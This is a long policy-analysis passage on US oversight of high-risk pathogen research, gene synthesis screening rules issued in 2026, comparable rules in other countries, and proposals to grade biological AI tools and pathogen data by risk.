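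In June, NIH (2025) told researchers how it would apply the order. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would end support for research covered by the order if it was done by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place. Researchers with NIH grants had to review their own projects.

NIH paused 40 projects under the order in 2025, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news article in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. But one of the seven outcomes in the order is resistance to useful treatments, a central problem in tuberculosis research. Some of the other paused projects studied the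 antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not directly use a pathogen.

The White House was supposed to produce the new policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

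| Policy | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven outcomes, if someone could directly misapply the results | Oversight by the funder and, later, the institution |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS or MERS | No new federal funding |
| Review framework, 2017 | Creating or enhancing a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Extra review before HHS funds the work |
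| Combined policy, 2024 | A longer list of agents with certain outcomes, or a pathogen with pandemic potential | Review by the institution and the funder |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin, one of seven outcomes and significant consequences for society | Suspension, or an end to funding for some foreign work |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and significant negative consequences for society | A funding ban, or review by an independent board in less certain cases |

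The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of the ones in natural life
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resist useful treatments or evade detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
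- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent

The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or cause food to deteriorate, even bread mould. Few experiments on bread mould could seriously damage public health or the economy, and the requirement for significant negative consequences is meant to exclude those that could not.

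Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could have those consequences. They may fund research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, but only after a review confirms that it isn't in the banned group.

The scientist in charge must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. If a funder is interested, the scientist and committee also write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. An independent board then makes a recommendation to the funder, ideally within 90 days. Officials can request a faster review when the work is critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency.

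An official at the institution must certify that each application is truthful. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. If ongoing work may have crossed into the banned group, the scientist must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, including by failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous, can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

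The policy does not prohibit developing "essential medical products" or countermeasures against biological weapons. A footnote also includes an instruction to weigh research's potential contribution to such countermeasures against its potential harm.

An institution that receives federal funding for life-science research must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report risky projects each year. The government merely encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

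### What was in force by December 2026

Most of the oversight system the policy calls for does not seem to exist yet. The board was due by 18 October 2026, and a public list of foreign entities of concern by 17 November. The policy gives two deadlines for agencies' guidance: 120 days (17 November 2026) in one section and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier one.

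By early December, no board, list or agency guidance appeared to be public. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's bulletin on regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to look out for guidance. NIH had moved much faster on the DNA-order policy, publishing guidance eight days after the White House released that policy.

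The National Science Foundation has proposed replacing "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function" in its grant rules, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. NIH has drafted a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

The 2025 suspension therefore continues. NIH plans to lift it once the guidance and the board are in place, and will then deal with the paused projects under the new rules. Until then, whether research is banned or only needs a review makes little practical difference to the scientists on those projects, because no one can review it yet.

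### Arguments over the ban

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argues that gain-of-function research of this kind "does not protect us from pandemics" and could start one if a virus escaped. If he is right that the benefits are small, a firm ban makes sense, because they would not justify even a low chance of a pandemic. He also argues that agencies should not review projects they want to fund, as they did under the earlier system. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such work.

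The concern about institutions reviewing their own work is a good one, and an independent board is a reasonable answer to it. The ban may change less than its supporters hope. Someone still has to decide whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, and the policy does not define that phrase. Reviewers made much the same judgement before, but they now make it when deciding which category a project belongs in.

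Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, supports stricter controls but thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Both outcomes are plausible. A university that wants to keep its grants could decide that a risk was not substantial and certify a dangerous experiment as safe, while a nervous one could send every study of drug resistance to the board.

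The penalties probably make institutions more cautious. A scientist who flags a harmless project loses a few months, while one who fails to flag a dangerous project could lose five years of funding. If many scientists respond by flagging everything, the board will spend much of its time on projects that pose little danger.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. There is little evidence of that intention, but the paused projects on tuberculosis and antibodies suggest that she is right to worry about the effect. She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results (虎嗅网). The government's definitions partly address this objection, because an experiment does not have the "potential" for a forbidden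 outcome if experts would consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. There is still a wide range of probabilities between "highly unlikely" and "substantial".

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but says that shutting down research in some of the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would prefer the country to invest in safe facilities and training. The society represents many of the scientists whose grants are at stake, so its opposition is not surprising. But better laboratories would reduce the chance of an accident without giving up the knowledge the research produces, and a ban on federal funding does not make work that continues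 elsewhere any safer.

The government replies that the policy is not meant to stop anyone from doing or publishing basic or applied research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". Bhattacharya has said that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research enormously benefits society (quoted in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*), and he presents the framework as aimed at the small part that could create extraordinary biological risks.

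The reassurance would be more convincing if the standard were as clear as ASPR says. The opening section says that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but the footnote on countermeasures makes weighing benefits against harms part of the definition of the banned research. The policy also allows funding for "potential" dangerous research after a review, then defines the safety plan for that review as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. Biologists applying for grants shouldn't have to reconcile these passages, even if a careful lawyer probably could.

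The agencies could clear up much of this with worked examples, as the FDA did when it used Drug A and Drug B to explain its ratings. Outcome definitions need such examples more than lists do. The 2012 list wrongly omitted coronaviruses, but anyone could see what was on it, and officials could have fixed the omission by adding a few names. When an outcome definition covers tuberculosis by mistake, someone has to work out which words caused the problem and whether changing them would leave something dangerous uncovered.

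The government still uses a list to control who may possess certain dangerous agents and toxins, under the Federal Select Agent Program, which remains in force alongside the new policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that no broader federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties. A list suits controls on possession because an inspector can check what is in a freezer but would struggle to check what a scientist expected an experiment to do.

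### Research that stays on a computer

Some research that could lead to a dangerous agent now takes place in silico, meaning entirely on a computer. The policy applies when a scientist proposes to create or modify an agent in a way that meets its definitions, even if the design came from software. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

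Suppose a university team with federal funding trains a biological AI tool and uses it to design an altered virus. Keeping the design on the team's computers doesn't break the ban. When the team applies for money to make the virus, the scientist in charge has to assess the experiment like any other risky one, regardless of how clever the software is or how good the team's intentions are.

The policy counts some computational work, including bioinformatics and genomics, as life-science research, and institutions must check all such research against the definitions. The team would therefore probably have to make a written statement about a proposal to build the tool. They would nearly always state that it raised no concern, because the banned category covers research "with a biological agent" and a computer model isn't one.

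The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work and where, not on what a model can do. A federal agency could not fund even a harmless protein-design model in a country of concern, but it could fund a much more capable one in Boston. If the Boston team then put its model online, people at institutions in that country could download it.

The ban would not have covered the 2022 experiment on toxic molecules, because the experiment was purely computational and because nerve agents such as VX are manufactured chemicals, not biological agents.

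The exclusion of computational work was deliberate. The advisory board had discussed the risk from software as early as 2022, including programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller's report that year. A 2024 opinion piece in *The New York Times* praised that year's policy but called for government rules on computational tools such as AI, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The hazard-based reviews that Hanke and colleagues propose would go further.

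The White House chose instead to have its Office of Science and Technology Policy convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as a new oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop AI. That description overstates the group's role, since the policy gives it no power to stop a project and no deadline for reporting.

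There are good arguments for the exclusion. A file can't escape from a laboratory and infect people, and preventing accidents is one of the policy's main aims. A design is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it. The seven outcomes are hard to predict even for a single experiment, and the developer of a general design tool would have to predict them for every experiment that every future user might base on it.

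These arguments are much stronger for accidents than for misuse, since someone planning to cause an outbreak will not apply for the grant that would trigger a review. As with the bird flu papers, officials may not discuss a danger until the information is out. A published model would be harder to withhold than a few paragraphs of a manuscript.

The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous new agent. The 2026 policy, written when the models were considerably better, does not repeat this recommendation, although the government could have asked for some care without banning anything.

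## Gene synthesis screening: control where a design becomes material

The July 2026 policy leaves most biological design work alone while it stays on a computer. To take a design further, a scientist usually needs DNA, and many laboratories order it online from companies that make the sequence they specify. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before making the DNA. Companies began screening voluntarily more than 20 years ago. In November 2026 the White House made it a condition of federal research money.

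### What happens to an order

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of DNA suppliers, published a common screening procedure in 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how it works. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases that include the genes of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more checks on the customer. Customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the company checks their names against government lists. Anyone ordering DNA from a tightly controlled pathogen must also explain what it is for. Since 2010, US guidance has advised companies to contact the FBI when they can't resolve their doubts.

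The comparison with the databases is a hazard test, because it depends on what the sequence is, not who wants it. The check on the customer is a use test. Under US guidance from 2023, the result of the hazard test decides how demanding the use test will be. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but they need to establish a legitimate purpose only when the order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to disease or toxicity. A student ordering part of a dangerous virus, for example, should be asked to show why they need it as well as who they are. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines hazard and purpose, but a DNA supplier can apply both tests before the material exists.

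Since 2017, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to researchers at genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. Working for a respectable employer is some evidence of a good purpose, but it doesn't prove what an employee intends. The rule could also shut out honest scientists who work alone, a problem the 2010 guidance had addressed by letting suppliers accept references for customers without an institution.

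The hazard test depends on knowing which sequences are dangerous, and a legal definition can get this wrong. A US law passed in 2004 made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and defined the virus as anything with at least 85% of its gene sequence. That arguably included vaccinia, the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

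### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, partly as a warning. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and wrote about how loosely such sales were controlled. Suppliers had begun to organise by then. According to Epstein and colleagues, the suppliers wanted both to prevent misuse and to have a say in any regulation before something bad happened.

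In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel that later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended common screening standards and suggested requiring scientists with federal money to buy from suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2010. According to a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, most companies were complying, but a funding condition would still give them a strong incentive to comply because federally supported scientists made up so much of the market.

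HHS revised its gene synthesis screening guidance in 2023. The earlier version focused on double-stranded DNA from regulated organisms. The revision added RNA, single-stranded DNA and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. It also included advice for research institutions and for makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

The funding condition came in 2024, as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called screening an "effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of biotechnology that uses AI. The framework would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that followed its rules. Suppliers would first look for sequences of concern at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) long, and the minimum would fall to 50 in October 2026,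 as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains.

The White House changed its definition of a dangerous sequence between the April and September versions of the framework. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, while the September version covered only those organisms' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The later definition is a better measure of hazard, since many of a dangerous bacterium's genes have routine functions. But applying it requires knowing what each gene does, and a 2010 National Academies study concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

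The framework's other weakness was that suppliers declared their own compliance. Biden's order had required two agencies to develop ways to check those declarations, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The funding condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

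They took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues (June 2026) found that American researchers were confused about which rules applied in the meantime. Some thought the 2023 guidance was still in effect, while others thought the 2024 framework had cancelled it.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The main duty falls on buyers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers.

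To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. The operators of the screening systems will report flagged orders directly to the FBI or other federal authorities, so reports won't depend only on suppliers, who may be reluctant to inform on their customers.

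NIST's role is the biggest change from 2024. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test screening systems and suppliers itself. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*. But he also points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

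The policy is also stricter about benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a check at the point of sale can't reveal what someone will make with the machine a year later. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who criticised the July policy, told *Science* that the requirement does nothing about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

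Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, the same maximum as in the July policy. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. University purchasing departments, which have not traditionally seen biosecurity as part of their job, will probably take notice of these penalties. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

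The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, and it will be fully in force in October 2027.

### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The share of DNA purchases made without federal funding could be quite different, since drug companies are among the main customers.

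The policy could still affect private buyers indirectly. A supplier that wants university customers has to set up a verified screening system and may find it simpler to screen every order. Esvelt hopes companies will do this. But NTI points out that nothing requires it, which suggests the rule about "every order" means every order from a buyer with federal funding. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen at all. The policy includes a hope that officials will apply it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it provides no way to make that happen.

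Only Congress can close this gap, and a law would be harder for a later president to undo than an executive policy. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require every company selling synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who order sequences of concern. The Department of Commerce would maintain the list of sequences, paying special attention to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A House bill, H.R. 10197, also has bipartisan support. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills into a law that covers all suppliers and requires binding rules within a year, with a review every two years.

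Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Some large DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, and the signers of a 2026 open letter asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, they include David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman's support is welcome, but he gives up little by offering it, because the bill would impose duties on companies that sell DNA, not on those that sell AI.

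Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever and that even bills with support from both parties get stuck. NTI's target is early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### Rules in other countries

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Union and New Zealand have proposed laws. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls the British approach partial adoption because companies can ignore the guidance.

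| | Status | Who has to screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 policy | Fully in force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded buyers | Buyers can lose federal funding |
| United Kingdom, screening guidance | Published in 2024 | Nobody, though the guidance covers suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines | None |
| European Union, proposed Biotech Act | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
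| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Stalled in 2026 | Suppliers, under rules that a regulator would write | Offences for breaking the rules |

The EU's proposal is the most ambitious of the four. It would also require benchtop synthesizers to have built-in screening and suppliers to report suspicious transactions. This would give Europe a hazard-based control on the products of biological AI tools even if the AI Act still did not cover the tools themselves. New Zealand's bill ran into trouble because it is part of a wider reform of the law on genetic modification, which is much more controversial than screening. Supporters of screening in other countries might prefer a separate bill.

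The British guidance is voluntary but detailed. For example, it recommends that suppliers ask regular customers to update their information every 18 months, and that both suppliers and customers keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years.

American rules may have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins write that the United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to meet American standards, so they think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This seems optimistic for the November policy, because a foreign supplier, like an American one, could screen only its federally funded American customers. The estimate is more believable for a law that covered the whole US market.

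### Why a physical checkpoint suits design tools

A DNA supplier doesn't need to know whether a sequence came from a specialist protein model, a chatbot or a biologist, because it applies the same tests to all of them. This avoids most of the problems that the European Commission has with ESM3, because the supplier doesn't have to decide whether a model is general-purpose, estimate how many operations went into training it, or work out whether a university published it in the course of a commercial activity. The tests also cover designs from models that anyone can download.

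Screening also leaves computation unregulated. A research group can train a biological AI tool, publish it and generate a million sequences without seeking approval. If it orders ten of them, the supplier screens only those ten. This is much less intrusive than regulating models, which would affect every user in order to stop very few of them.

A supplier also has better information than a model developer. It must know the exact sequence to make the DNA, and it has the customer's name, payment and delivery address. There are also far fewer suppliers to regulate than AI users. Zakaria and colleagues cite an industry map showing just over 700 known suppliers worldwide, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run a published model.

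Distance from patients would be a poor guide to where screening belongs. A laboratory may order DNA years before anyone tests a medicine in people, if the work leads to a medicine at all. Tiers based on harm to patients would put the order near the bottom, along with the model that produced the design. But the order matters a great deal for preventing misuse, because it is one of the last points at which someone outside the laboratory can review the design and refuse to make it.

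Screening is cheap compared with most alternatives, so it doesn't have to prevent many disasters to be worthwhile. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought among scientists that regards screening requirements as largely for show, because universities already oversee work with dangerous organisms. Others have argued that buying DNA is only the start of a complicated process that takes skills people can't learn from a document. Both are good reasons not to exaggerate the danger from a single order, but university oversight doesn't reach people outside universities, and the need for rare skills is less reassuring about someone who already has them.

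### Coverage and cost

Screening works only if most suppliers do it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a map of about 700 suppliers, only 69 of which had publicly identifiable screening arrangements. The real number is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) strategy aims for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also aims to keep potential attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it means the public may never get a good measure of progress.

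Companies that screen orders pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the cost as modest but says that the market favours companies that avoid it. Software can compare sequences cheaply, but experts have to investigate the matches, and the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the price of experts. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing the experts with an automatic check against a curated, continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics objected that this would be less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers dropped the plan within months.

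Free software has since made it easier for small suppliers to start screening. One system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays secret and nobody can search the database for a list of dangerous sequences. This deals fairly well with two problems that arose with chemicals, where companies want to protect unpublished molecules and a public list of poisons may help poisoners. People still need to follow up doubtful orders. Mehta and Hopkins worry that large companies will cope with the rules more easily than small ones, and want more independent screening services so that each supplier doesn't have to build its own.

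A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the advantage of not screening, at least within one country. This is probably why an industry would ask to be regulated. A funding condition helps less, because a company that doesn't screen can give up federally funded customers and compete for the rest on price.

### Designs and developers outside the check

According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools might fail to recognise some AI-designed sequences and is working with industry to revise the standards. Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening. They welcome the November policy as a big step, but accept that screening could turn out to be less robust than they had hoped and say they would then give it a lower priority.

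The November policy may not place any duty on the developers of design tools. If a developer releases a model that makes harmful designs much easier to produce, DNA suppliers have to deal with the consequences and pay for the extra checks, so the developer has little financial reason to test the model first. A design can also spread between computers before anyone orders DNA, and a supplier's refusal doesn't delete it. Zakaria and colleagues therefore treat screening as one of several imperfect layers of protection, alongside export controls, institutional oversight and controls on AI design tools. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

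Screening suits models that design proteins or genomes, because biologists usually need DNA or RNA to make what those models design. It doesn't catch small molecules, because chemists make them without ordering genes and the November policy covers only synthetic DNA and RNA and the machines that produce them. Making any of the 40,000 molecules from the 2022 experiment would not have required an order from a DNA supplier, and custom chemical manufacturers have no equivalent international duty to screen their orders.

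## Proposals to grade biological AI tools and data by danger

DNA suppliers check a design only when someone wants to make it. Several groups propose acting earlier, by grading the AI tools that produce designs, or their training data, according to how much harm they could do. Most tools and data would stay open to everyone, but people who wanted the most dangerous ones would have to show who they are and why they need them. Grading the tools would require someone to find out what each one can do.

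### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based its reporting requirements on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), developers had to report to the government if training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead) explains that developers over the lower threshold had to describe their plans and how they would manage the risks, including any work to find dangerous capabilities and to protect the model from theft.

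The order, since revoked, did not stop anyone from training or publishing a model, and its biological threshold affected very few developers. In 2024, Halstead found no more than three publicly known models above that threshold.

A separate threshold was reasonable because specialist biological models need much less computation than large language models. But computation predicts the abilities of biological models less well. Language models all do roughly the same thing, and more training has fairly reliably made them better at it. Biological AI tools do such different things that two tools trained with the same amount of computation may have very different abilities.

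In Rivera's example, AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, took 1.38×10^23 operations to train, just above the threshold. A protein-design model from David Baker's laboratory took 2.14×10^20, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create hazards more readily than predicting their structures, but only AlphaFold 3 was large enough for the reporting rule. Even among tools that do the same job, size isn't a good guide to performance. On one public set of tests, in which models predict how mutations affect a protein, a small and fairly simple model came tenth out of 72, ahead of some much larger ones.

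The order's category of biological models also had unclear boundaries. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that such definitions often depend on what share of the training data is biological, which a developer can easily change. A fixed computation threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from less computation.

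Developers can estimate computation fairly easily, as the European Commission noted, and an official can check the figure without knowing any biology. Nobody has to get a dangerous design out of a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. Rivera would replace computation thresholds with capability thresholds, which are closer to what people are worried about but have none of these practical advantages.

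### The Global Risk Index

Toby Webster and colleagues published the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* in September 2025 as a joint project of RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe (Zakaria, 2026), the team searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, small-molecule design, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for a full assessment.

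RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated each tool on how much its abilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was. It also mapped the tools onto the steps between a harmful idea and actual harm. It then combined the ratings into a composite score, which placed each tool in one of three groups. It classed 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

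The team rated 23% of the fully assessed tools Red, but it had deliberately picked advanced tools, so that share can't be applied to all biological AI tools. The 13 Red tools make up only about 1% of the 1,131, though the true share could be higher because the remaining tools did not get a full assessment. A Red rating is a recommendation to act, not a finding that the tool would make an attack succeed.

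Counting availability makes the index partly a measure of risk rather than hazard, since a model's abilities don't depend on how many people have a copy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes similar tiers, which combine a tool's capability with its accessibility and the possible consequences, and treats the tier as dependent on context. This is a sensible way to decide which tools need attention now, but it means that a tool's rating should rise when its developer releases it for anyone to download, even though the software hasn't changed. The rating can't easily come down again, because nobody can recall the copies.

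Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a ranking of this kind soon goes out of date. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically, sort them with the help of a language model and pass the worrying ones to experts. It also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The public will see summaries, and only trusted government users will get the detailed assessments, which seems reasonable because a detailed ranking could help an attacker.

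### Matching checks on users to the tool

A government can use the index to see which tools to worry about, but a developer also needs to know how to handle one. Carter and Butchello (2026) try to provide this guidance in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Managed access means giving users different levels of access to a tool according to its danger and their credentials. They propose four levels of risk and two kinds of access. A user can either get a full copy of the model or send requests to it through an online interface while the model stays on someone else's computers.

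| Risk level of the tool | Who can have a full copy | Who can use it online, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

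Keeping a model online instead of releasing full copies lowers the checks by one level, except at the lowest level, which has no checks. The host can watch for unusual requests, ask heavy users for more information and keep any safeguards in place. Someone with a full copy can run it, change it or pass it on without anyone else knowing.

For a level 2 tool, the host would confirm a user's email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it would check the user's identity more carefully, perhaps with a video call, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community. At level 4, it would ask about the project, and might look at funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA suppliers use. The suppliers' checks on their riskiest orders are stricter than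 even the framework's level 4 checks, which makes sense because suppliers send customers physical material.

As in DNA screening, how much the user has to prove depends on the hazard, but there is no database of dangerous software to compare a tool with. Carter and Butchello give developers a set of misuse scenarios, adapted from the Global Risk Index, and some factors that should raise a tool's level, such as the ability to work across many kinds of organism. Their example of a level 1 tool is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. A broad model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA sequences, but whose results have not been tested in a laboratory, would be level 2. They expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4.

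Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with each assessment, but Carter and Butchello accept that many developers have no access to them. Developers would therefore often grade their own work. A laboratory that wants other scientists to use and cite its model has a reason to place it at level 1, and because the framework is voluntary, nobody would overrule that rating.

Some developers already restrict access, often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the full model only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Drug companies tend to keep their design tools secret. Universities would have to change more under a framework based on danger, because they usually give their models away.

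### Restricting new data instead of models

In *Science* in February 2026, a group of biologists, lawyers and security researchers proposed restricting data. Their second paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the technical side. The group argues that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. When the developers of two leading biological models left out data on certain viruses, the models became noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses.

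The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, would contain the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The four levels above it would cover data about viruses, with stricter controls on data more likely to give a model a dangerous ability. The names come from laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of levels don't correspond.

Possible controls include checking users' identities, recording who views the data and limiting how much anyone can download. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. These are secure computer systems. Scientists run their software on the data inside them and can take away only results that have passed a check. Researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study health records.

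The controls would apply to new data before most developers could get them, and would not remove anything from existing public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save lives. That exception seems right, though some data would become public when scientists were producing the most.

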